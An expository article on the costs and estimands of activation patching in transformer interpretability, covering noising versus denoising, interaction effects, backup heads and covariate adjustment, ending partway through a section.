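# Identifying a model component's causal effect with the fewest and cheapest interventions

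## Networks, interventions and what an experiment costs

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but it doesn't reveal what each part of the network does. Researchers find that out largely by experiment. They run the network on an input, overwrite the value that one part has just computed, let the computation continue, and see how the output changes. Overwriting the value is an intervention, and the resulting change in the output is the part's causal effect.

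Every such experiment means running the network again. For a small network divided into a few hundred parts, this takes very little compute. A large network divided finely can require billions of experiments, most of which find almost no effect. The problem is harder in medicine and economics, where an experiment may be expensive, unethical or impossible. Causal inference, the branch of statistics developed for such cases, has methods for deciding when existing records can replace an experiment and for finding the cheapest set of experiments that suffices. How much these methods help with a neural network depends on how the network is built.

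### The network as a causal graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next. The model keeps one vector for each token position, containing a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds to it. A layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons, processes each position separately.

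*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) has the arithmetic of a layer in compact form. If x is the vector that enters the layer at some position, then

a = Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

m = MLP(x + a)

output = x + a + m

The bare x in the last line is the skip connection, which adds the layer's input to the layer's own contributions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and point out that at any depth it is the sum of the token's first encoding and everything that earlier layers have added. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream independently of the others, so a researcher can treat a single head as a separate component. The first encoding also has a direct route to the output logits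 that goes through no layer.

A component is any part of the network whose activation, the value it computes on a given input, a researcher can read and overwrite: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron. Draw an arrow from each component to every component that uses its output, and the result is a causal graph. In most sciences such a graph is a hypothesis. For a network, anyone with the code can draw it exactly, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accordingly calls neural networks complete causal graphs, because they fully explain how any valid input turns into an output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the formal version. The input is the only exogenous variable, meaning the only source of variation from outside the graph. Every activation is a fixed function of the values that feed into it, and there is no randomness inside.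 The same prompt therefore produces the same activations each time. (A chatbot that gives different answers to the same question does so because its software picks the next token at random once the logits are in.)

That is a much better starting point than epidemiologists usually have, but the input still drives everything at once. If a certain head is very active whenever the model answers "Mary", the prompt may be responsible for both the activity and the answer, with the head contributing nothing. The prompt has many ways to reach the output without passing through that head. As Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, skip connections provide a bypass around every component in a transformer, and for an attention head the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

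An intervention avoids the difficulty by cutting the arrows that lead into the component. In the notation of causal inference, do(M = m) sets component M to the value m, regardless of the prompt, and leaves the rest of the network to compute as usual. The new value affects everything downstream of M and nothing upstream.

### One patching experiment from start to finish

In activation patching, the value m is the same component's activation on another input. The researcher chooses a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in one detail and call for different answers, then copies activations from the model's run on one into its run on the other.

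A popular test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", a competent model continues with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right continuation is "John". TransformerLens is a software library that lets researchers read and overwrite activations. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, one of its tutorial notebooks, includes this pair among its examples and gives measurements from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. The metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

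*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the clean run, the researcher feeds the model the clean prompt and stores the activations of all components of interest. On this prompt, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit 3.337 higher than "John". A difference in logits is also a difference in log-probabilities, so the model rates "Mary" about 28 times (e to the power 3.337) as probable as "John". In the corrupted run, "John" is ahead by 3.202, so the metric, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is −3.202. In the patched run, the researcher feeds the model the corrupted prompt again but replaces the activation of a chosen component, such as one attention head, with its stored clean activation. The later layers then use the replacement, and the model produces a third logit difference.

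Raw logit differences are hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda rescale them:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a recovery of 1 means that patching this one component fully restored the clean answer. If the patched run ended at a hypothetical +1.0, the recovery would be (1.0 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202), or about 0.64. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising. Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is called noising and measures a different quantity.

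Repeating the patched run for every component gives a sweep. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda reports a sweep for a nearly identical sentence pair, patching the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the second mention of the giver's name restore the clean answer. This changes fairly sharply around layers 7 and 8, after which only patches at the final token restore it. The sweep shows where the deciding information is at each layer and roughly which layers move it.

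Some of these patched runs are unnecessary because their result is certain beforehand. In a model like GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The two prompts are identical up to the second name, so every activation before that point is the same in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. In the TransformerLens pair, the second name is the eleventh of 15 tokens. A researcher who patches each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately at each position therefore needs only 144 × 5 = 720 runs, rather than 2,160 for all 15 positions. The tokens of the two prompts must also line up, so the notebook uses one-token names and prompts of equal length.

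### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation, an older kind of experiment, removes the component's contribution instead of exchanging one detail of it. Types of ablation differ in what they substitute for that contribution.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mueller regards this as generally unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero. A head's output may contain a constant part, the same on every prompt, that later layers came to depend on during training. Zeroing the head removes this part too, so the model's output may suffer for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour under study. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a sample of general text, which keeps the constant part and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on an unrelated input. The mechanics are the same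 as in patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt, but the input is chosen at random, so the patch carries over everything the component encodes about that input.

These interventions measure different effects. Nanda notes that the John-and-Mary pair can't be used to find out how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that is true of both prompts. A component with that job would have much the same activation in the two runs, so patching it would hardly change the output, whereas zeroing it could make the answer wrong. A large effect under zero ablation and a negligible one under patching can therefore both be correct for the same component. The interventions differ little in the compute they need. Each takes one run of the network per component and prompt, and mean ablation also needs a batch of ordinary runs beforehand to compute the averages.

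### Identification, estimation and approximation

Suppose a research group reports that an attention head raises the logit difference by 0.5 on IOI-type sentences. To judge whether that figure is right, we first need to know what quantity it estimates. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this quantity the estimand, a term from statistics for the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. Asiaee writes it as an average over a stated population of prompts and a stated set of interventions. Even once the estimand is defined, the figure of 0.5 can still be wrong in separate ways, which the phrase "measuring an effect" usually doesn't distinguish.

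An effect is *identified* if, leaving sampling error aside, the available data and the causal graph are compatible with only one value of it. Joshi and colleagues give an example where identification fails, in which activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. The effect of changing those activations is still unidentified, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. More recordings of the same kind would not resolve this. Identification is trivial if the researcher can carry out the exact intervention that the estimand specifies. It becomes uncertain when the researcher tries to save resources by relying on recorded activations alone or by intervening somewhere else.

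*Estimation* is the step from finitely many prompts to the whole population. Because the network is deterministic, one patched run on one prompt pair gives the exact effect for that pair. The uncertainty comes entirely from the prompts left out, and it can be considerable. Across the eight IOI prompts in the TransformerLens notebook, the logit difference in favour of the right name averages 3.552 but ranges from 1.720 to 5.767, even without any patching. It can vary nearly as much within a single sentence frame. With Dan and Sid as the names, the logit difference is 1.720 when "Dan" is the right answer and 5.281 when "Sid" is. Running more prompts reduces this kind of error.

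Using more prompts does not reduce approximation error, which arises when a researcher replaces the intervention with a calculation that needs less compute and should give roughly the same number. Attribution patching, for example, uses gradients to score all components at once. Averaging an approximate score over ten thousand prompts gives a very narrow confidence interval, but that interval may be centered on the wrong value. Researchers can check this by running some of the real interventions and comparing the results.

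Joshi and colleagues say that interventional evidence is costly and that identification guarantees can reduce the cost of experimenting. That seems right, though for network components the size of the saving depends on how much the experiments would cost without those guarantees.

### Counting the passes

The natural unit of cost is the patched pass, one forward pass of the network with an intervention in place. For K components and n prompt pairs, a sweep takes

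K × n patched passes + 2n ordinary passes

where the second term covers the clean and the corrupted run of each pair. These two runs serve for all K components, so for any sizeable K their share is negligible. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, patched the heads of GPT-2 small one by one and averaged over 500 prompts. With 144 heads that comes to 72,000 patched passes and 1,000 ordinary ones for each way of corrupting the prompts. On a model as small as this one, it is no great hardship.

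K is the number that can become very large, because it depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Nanda uses the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. It has 1,200 heads, and patching each of them separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes for a single prompt pair. By the same dimensions, the model has 307,200 neurons, and patching each of those at each position takes about 31 million passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron components in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each neuron counted once per position.

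| Components patched | Patched passes for one prompt pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, heads at all positions together | 144 |
| GPT-2 XL, heads at each of 100 positions | 120,000 |
| GPT-2 XL, neurons at each of 100 positions | about 31 million |
| Chinchilla 70B, neurons at each of 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion |

A cluster that ran a thousand passes of Chinchilla per second would need 31 days for the last row, and that covers only one prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues note that averaging over a population of prompts multiplies the number of passes again. They used 120 pairs in one test on a smaller model. With that many pairs, the Chinchilla computation would take about ten years.

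Patching doesn't always require much computation. Kramár and colleagues say there is no performance problem to solve when components are coarse and prompts are short, as in much of the literature. A patch in layer 30 also leaves layers 1 to 29 unchanged, so a program can restart from stored values at layer 30. This saves about half the arithmetic when the components are spread evenly through the network. Running many patched passes in parallel saves time but not computation. Even with both techniques, the computation grows in proportion to K, and researchers still run into this problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, names the full extra pass for every layer and position as the method's main drawback.

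Most of the passes reveal little. The known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the set of components that together carry out the task, has 26 heads, so a sweep of all 144 spends about four fifths of its passes on heads outside the circuit. Kramár and colleagues note that case studies of many complex behaviours have likewise traced them to sparse parts of the network. A sweep of 2.7 billion neuron components would presumably waste a far larger share of its passes.

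### Costs that the count leaves out

A forward pass yields one next token, but some behaviours show only in a long answer, so each experiment on them requires the model to write one. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), for example, examines how reasoning before the answer affects how well a model follows instructions. Its sweeps covered only three components per layer (attention, MLP and residual stream) on 215 cases, but each patched run could generate up to 4,096 tokens. On one data-centre GPU, the sweeps took a few hours for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and roughly a day per model for larger ones.

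At two bytes per number, Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations on one long prompt take up 5.4 gigabytes of memory. A study with hundreds of prompts must either store that much for each prompt or recompute the activations. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* reports moving stored activations from the GPU to the computer's main memory between runs.

Access also limits which experiments a researcher can run. Someone who can use a model only through a company's text interface can neither read nor overwrite its activations, so they cannot run a patched pass at all. There are intermediate cases, such as having an archive of recorded activations from a model that can no longer be run, which lets a researcher read activations but not overwrite them.

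Finally, an intervention can force a component into a state that it never reaches by itself, so the pass takes the usual amount of compute but measures unnatural behavior. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution using only values that the component takes on some prompt, which excludes zero and mean ablation. Even a patch from a matched prompt puts one clean activation among corrupted ones, and that combination may not occur on any prompt, though each activation is realistic. Adding random noise to the encodings of the key tokens, a popular way to corrupt a prompt without writing a new one, creates even less realistic states. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers that store facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as token swapping did. In the IOI task, noise made one head of GPT-2 small look harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helps.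 They inspected the head and found that its normal response to a repeated name had largely disappeared under the noise. They describe their evidence as tentative but recommend swapping tokens. Swapping needs no extra passes, but somebody has to prepare the matched prompts, and Zhang and Nanda put together 145 pairs for their tests of factual recall.

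## Deciding which effect of the component to measure

On the IOI task, patching head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (L9H9) changes the logit difference by an average of 2.575 when denoising and 0.294 when noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both on the same 1,000 prompt pairs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.073 and ±0.037. Neither number is wrong, because they estimate different quantities, and more prompts would only make each estimate more precise.

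The choice of effect determines which heads look important, and therefore which heads a study examines further. Following up 26 shortlisted heads on 1,000 prompt pairs takes 26,000 patched passes, and most of those are wasted if the heads were shortlisted using the wrong effect. Choosing the effect takes no computation, so it makes sense to do that first.

### Effects of the prompt and effects of the component

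The terms *total*, *direct* and *indirect effect* come from mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that studies the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In a patching study, the cause is the change from the corrupted prompt, a', to the clean prompt, a. If Y is the output metric, such as the logit difference, the total effect is Y(a) − Y(a'). For the John-and-Mary pair, this is 3.337 − (−3.202), or about 6.5. The indirect effect through a component M is the part that reaches the output through M, and the direct effect is the part that does not pass through M.

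Interpretability researchers also use "total effect" and "direct effect" for a component's effect on the output, which changes what the terms refer to. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates this usage with a graph in which A feeds B directly and also feeds C, which in turn feeds B. Overwriting A changes B by A's total effect. Overwriting only the value that B receives from A, while C still gets the original, changes B by A's direct effect. Patching a whole head and letting the later layers respond therefore measures the head's total effect on the output, which is also the prompt's indirect effect through the head. Researchers who report a "direct effect" should state what it is the effect of.

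### What noising and denoising measure

Write Y(a', M(a)) for the metric on the corrupted prompt when M has its clean value, which is the result of denoising. Noising gives Y(a, M(a')), the metric on the clean prompt when M has its corrupted value. The two procedures measure

PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

PIE stands for pure indirect effect and NIE for natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that they differ by an interaction effect:

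NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

Adding PIE to INT confirms this, because the terms Y(a', M(a)) and Y(a') cancel and leave NIE. Both PIE and NIE measure the difference M's clean value makes, but PIE measures it while the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt, and NIE while the rest runs on the clean one. A positive INT means the clean state of the network amplifies the component's effect, and a negative INT means it makes the component partly redundant.

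Suppose a component and its bypass each carry a 1 on the clean prompt and a 0 on the corrupted one. The output is also 1 or 0 and depends on these values in one of two ways.

| | Output needs both | Either one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(a) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, Y(a') | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising run, Y(a', M(a)) | 0 | 1 |
| Noising run, Y(a, M(a')) | 0 | 1 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 |
| NIE | 1 | 0 |
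| INT | 1 | −1 |

If the output requires both the component and the bypass, corrupting the component alone destroys the output, but restoring it alone has no effect because the bypass is still corrupted. If either one suffices, restoring the component alone restores the output, but corrupting it alone has no effect because the bypass still carries the signal. In one of these two cases, a sweep that only restores components or only corrupts them would therefore give a score of zero to a component that matters.

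The total effect is 1 in both cases. In general it equals PIE + PDE + INT. PDE, the pure direct effect, is Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), the effect through the bypass while M keeps its corrupted value. INT cannot be attributed to either route alone. Noising counts all of it as part of the component's effect, while denoising leaves it in the bypass's share.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same contrast in terms of AND and OR gates. They say denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, noising either the head or the neuron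 breaks the answer, but only denoising the neuron restores it. The neuron's clean activation already contains the results of everything upstream, whereas denoising the head restores "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted. Denoising therefore tends to favour late components over the early ones that supply their inputs.

The abbreviation NIE can be confusing. Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of natural indirect effects keeps the rest of the system at its baseline, so his NIE is the denoising quantity, called PIE here. In *Slaying the Hydra*, a follow-up by a partly different team, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) note that the noising quantity is also called the total indirect effect. A study can avoid this confusion by including its formula.

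### When the interaction is small

INT has a geometric meaning. Let z be the residual stream at the point where M writes to it, and let Ψ(z) be the metric the rest of the network computes from z. Going from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes M's contribution to the stream by a vector δ_M and the bypass's by δ_B. Because the stream is a sum, the values of z in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram: z' in the corrupted run, z' + δ_M after denoising, z' + δ_B after noising, and z' + δ_M + δ_B in the clean run.

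PIE is the change in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, and NIE is the change along the opposite side. If Ψ has a constant slope, the two are equal. INT measures how much the slope in the direction of δ_M changes on the way across in the direction of δ_B, which makes it a second derivative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues integrate over the parallelogram and get

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

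where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ averaged over the parallelogram, and the last factor is the strongest curvature anywhere on it. The toy case in which the output needs both fits the formula. There the output is the product of the two signals, so the mixed second derivative is 1, both steps have length 1, and INT is 1.

INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of the two add up, as they do wherever the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant). A transformer's later layers are generally not affine, because attention, normalisation and the MLPs' activation functions are nonlinear. Computing the bound for a real network would be a lot of work for little gain, since patching in the second direction gives INT directly. The bound is more useful for predicting which designs will produce large interactions.

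The measurements agree with it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Three heads of the circuit are in GPT-2 small's last layer, where only one MLP and a final normalisation come between them and the logits. Their INT values are 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021, far smaller than those of most earlier heads in the circuit, though three heads are not much evidence.

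The same paper tested transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into network weights and gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Researchers use compiled models to check circuit-finding methods because the right answer is known, but success on these models is little evidence that a method can handle interactions.

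### How far the rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in trained models. They patched every attention head in both directions on five tasks, averaged each head's NIE and PIE over the prompts, and ranked the heads by each average. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

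For GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names, a corruption called pABC. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on Greater-Than, where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. Larger models showed even less agreement on the tasks whose two prompts differ most, with correlations of 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI with pABC and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

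Even the important heads of the IOI circuit change rank a lot. This matters because a low correlation alone may overstate the problem, since most heads have almost no effect on a given task but their order counts as much as the order of the important ones. The table lists some of the important heads, with pABC as the corruption and all 144 heads ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
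|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L4H11 | previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

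Name movers copy the right name to the output. The induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads detect that the other name has already occurred, and the S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from that name. Negative name movers push towards the wrong answer.

The name movers resemble the toy case in which either route suffices. L9H6, one of the strongest name movers, is an extreme example. Corrupting it in the clean run raises the logit difference, so it would look harmful in a noising sweep. The heads that detect repetition resemble the case in which the output needs both routes. In a run on the pABC prompt, the signal from one of these heads is of little use without the others. The known circuit has 26 heads. The top 26 heads by PIE include only one of the nine that detect repetition, while the top 26 by NIE include all nine but leave out L9H6.

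Neither ranking can substitute for the other, so finding both kinds of head requires both sweeps. For GPT-2 small, that means 288 patched passes per prompt pair instead of 144. INT can then be calculated by subtraction. The second sweep adds little when the prompts are as similar as those in the agreement task. A small trial can show whether they are, and running both directions on ten prompt pairs takes 2,880 passes. If INT is negligible for the heads that matter, the main study can use one direction.

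### Backup heads

Even both sweeps together can miss a component that contributes only when another one fails. "Interpretability in the Wild" found such heads in the IOI circuit by knocking out all three name movers at once and looking for heads whose direct effect on the logit difference then passed a threshold. It labelled eight heads as backup name movers. Other work has found the same kind of self-repair between whole layers, known as the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the compensation there was about 70%, so a component that adds 1.0 would appear to add only 0.3.

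Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effects of the eight backup heads change when the name movers are disabled. The NIE of L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 hurts performance in the intact model, with an NIE of −0.36, but helps by 0.24 when the name movers are disabled. Patching L11H2 alone barely reveals this change, since its PIE is also −0.36 and its INT is 0.002.

A negative INT doesn't reliably identify backups either. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all have a negative INT and behave like name movers, but their effects change by at most 0.02 when the actual name movers are absent. INT compares a head with the entire rest of the network, so it doesn't show which other component is responsible. Finding that out requires patching several components in the same pass.

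Researchers can also prevent the compensation while measuring. Slaying the Hydra borrows an idea from the philosophy of causation, where the standard example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so her throw makes a difference only if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. In a network, the researcher noises a component and pins some downstream components, called witnesses, to their clean values so that they can't compensate. On IOI, the backup name movers scored higher (0.74) than the primary ones (0.14) under ordinary noising. When the results were averaged over randomly drawn sets of pinned witnesses, the primary name movers scored higher (1.16) than the backups (0.60).

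The pinned version takes no more computation per pass, but it measures a network that has lost part of its normal response. The experimenter must also judge which witnesses to pin. When *Slaying the Hydra* used pinning to search for circuits, pinning all eligible heads gave worse circuits by every measure on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and mixed results on Qwen3-1.7B.

### Effects along a single path

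Patching a component changes the input of every component that reads its output. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and a later head B, which reads A, reduces it by 0.7 in response. The measured effect of patching A is then 0.3. A head that adds 0.3 and that no later head counteracts would give the same result, so this experiment can't show whether A has a small effect of its own or a large one that B partly cancels.

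A path-specific effect separates the contributions of different routes. The researcher selects a set of edges in the causal graph, lets these carry the change from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and keeps every other edge at its corrupted value. In the example, the effect is 1.0 along the edge from A to the output and −0.7 along the path from A through B. PIE is also a path-specific effect, because it lets the change through M and blocks it on the bypass.

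In most sciences, the effect along a single causal path can be impossible to obtain. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that the obstacle is a "recanting witness", which Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe as a variable that lies both on the path of interest and on another path to the outcome. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure, which affects the kidneys and the heart, both of which affect survival. Measuring the effect through the kidneys alone would require a patient's kidneys to respond to low blood pressure while the same patient's heart responds to high blood pressure, which no trial can arrange.

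Every component M in a transformer has a recanting witness, because the residual stream feeds both M and the skip connection around it. But a researcher can rerun a network under the same conditions, which is impossible with a patient. Denoising makes M behave as though the stream were clean while the skip connection carries the corrupted stream, so the researcher can measure PIE exactly.

To separate the routes that lead *out* of a component A, a researcher can use path patching, which overwrites A's contribution only in the input of one chosen reader, such as B, and gives all other readers A's original output. Changing A itself can't separate these routes, because everything that reads A receives the same value. The residual stream makes path patching easy, because A's output is one term of a sum and a program can replace that term for one reader alone. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path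 patching for distinguishing mediation, where A acts through B, from cases in which A acts directly and B only boosts or dampens the signal. An edge, like a component, can be noised or denoised, so the researcher still has to state which was done.

Measuring effects between pairs of heads takes many more experiments than measuring the effect of each head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, 66 times as many. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse components and using path patching last, when few candidates remain.

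### Replacement values, prompts and metrics

Patching reveals only components that respond to the change of prompt, so the corrupted prompt determines which information the experiment traces. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the clean prompt locates the parts that register the language.

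A closely matched pair also reduces INT, because δ_M and δ_B are small, but this isn't always an advantage. When the corrupted IOI prompt merely swaps the two names, NIE and PIE nearly agree, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second with pABC. The rankings agree because the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the experiment barely tests the heads that detect repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow changes to explore what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

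The choice of replacement value can leave some estimands undefined. Mean ablation inserts an activation that no single prompt produces, so there is no corrupted prompt a' on which to run the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that PIE and INT are therefore undefined under mean ablation.

The metric is part of Ψ, so it can create an interaction by itself. Suppose a component and its bypass each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0, and the model chooses between two answers. In logits, NIE and PIE are both 2 and INT is 0. In probabilities, the corrupted run gives 0.50, either patched run gives 0.88 and the clean run gives 0.98, so PIE is 0.38, NIE is 0.10 and INT is −0.28, although the network has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for this sort of reason. But in denoising, the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so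 a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They advise checking both logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the pass is done.

### Stating the assumptions

A patched pass identifies the effect of that particular patch, but researchers usually want to claim more, for example that a set of heads *is* the mechanism behind a behaviour. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that such claims rest on assumptions that researchers rarely state. For activation patching, they list completeness (the chosen components account for all causal routes), exclusivity (the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits) and a metric that captures the behaviour. They want researchers to say in the abstract whether a claim is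 causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect, and number the assumptions in the main text. They also ask for a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for each core assumption, and an explanation of what would change if it failed.

Their evidence for the problem is thin. They selected ten papers by hand, had one person code them, and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. They report the same for 30 more papers, but the coders there worked from titles, abstracts and similar details, where no such section could appear. They are also a little harsh on the original IOI study when they say it never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. That study found the backup heads by knocking out the name movers, which is effectively a test of exclusivity. Exclusivity failed the test, which matters when interpreting NIE scores on this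 task.

Joshi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method supports. They also hold that patching alone can't establish what the model would have done on a particular prompt without a component. That seems too strict for components of a deterministic network, because we can find out by running the prompt again with the chosen replacement. Their caution does apply to claims about a concept that an activation supposedly encodes, because the patch may also change other information.

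No direct reply to Lin and Liu seems to have appeared, but they answer some likely objections themselves. To the view that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, they respond that authors who avoid causal language are exempt. They concede that a compulsory section could turn into boilerplate and leave it to reviewers to prevent this. For a patching study, at any rate, disclosure need not take up much room. Most of it fits into a statement like this one:

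> How much does [metric] change, on average over [population of prompt pairs], when [component, at which token positions] takes its value from [source prompt] in a run on [starting prompt], while [which later components recompute, which stay pinned, or which single reader receives the new value]? Interpreting the answer as [claim about the component] also assumes [assumption], which [test] could refute.

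For noising L9H9, the question might be how much the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name changes, averaged over IOI prompts from a fixed set of templates. The model runs on the clean prompt, but L9H9 takes the value it has on a pABC prompt with the same template, at all positions, and all later components recompute. Interpreting the answer as the head's full contribution assumes that no later head compensates for its loss. Repeating the experiment with the later heads held fixed could refute that assumption.

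## Checking whether recorded activations can replace an experiment

The 1,000 ordinary passes in a 500-pair sweep of GPT-2 small's heads already provide every head's activation and the model's answer on every prompt. If researchers could calculate the heads' effects from those records, they could skip all 72,000 patched passes.

Causal inference has exact conditions for when recorded data can replace an experiment. A complete record of a network's activations violates one of them, called positivity, because of how a network computes. The record has no hidden variables, so it otherwise seems to meet the conditions better than any hospital database could.

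### Confounding and adjustment

Confounding occurs when something other than M's effect on the output Y, usually a common cause, makes M and Y vary together. Suppose half the prompts in a sample repeat a name (Z = 1) and half don't (Z = 0). M is 1 on 80% of the prompts that repeat a name and on 20% of the others, and is 0 on the rest. The output is Y = M + 2Z, so switching M from 0 to 1 adds 1 to Y. But Y averages 2.6 on prompts with M = 1 and 0.4 on prompts with M = 0. The difference is 2.2 rather than 1 because prompts with M = 1 are more likely to repeat a name, which itself adds 2 to Y.

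Comparing prompts with the same Z removes the problem. The difference is 1 among prompts that repeat a name and 1 among those that don't. The adjustment formula turns this comparison into a general rule:

P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σ_z P(Y | M = m, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Every term on the right side of the formula can be computed from recorded activations. The formula weights each kind of prompt by its share of the whole sample, while the naive comparison is biased because it weights each kind by its share among prompts with M = m.

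Only some choices of Z are valid. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, start from Judea Pearl's back-door criterion. A back-door path connects M to Y and begins with an arrow into M, such as M ← Z → Y. A set of recorded variables is an adjustment set if it contains nothing downstream of M and blocks every back-door path. Adjusting for a variable blocks a path on which that variable is a common cause or an intermediate step. If two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked, and adjusting for that variable would open it.

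The back-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so Shpitser and colleagues give a complete one with two requirements:

- The set contains no variable that lies on a causal path from M to Y (M itself aside), and no descendant of such a variable.
- The set blocks every non-causal path between M and Y.

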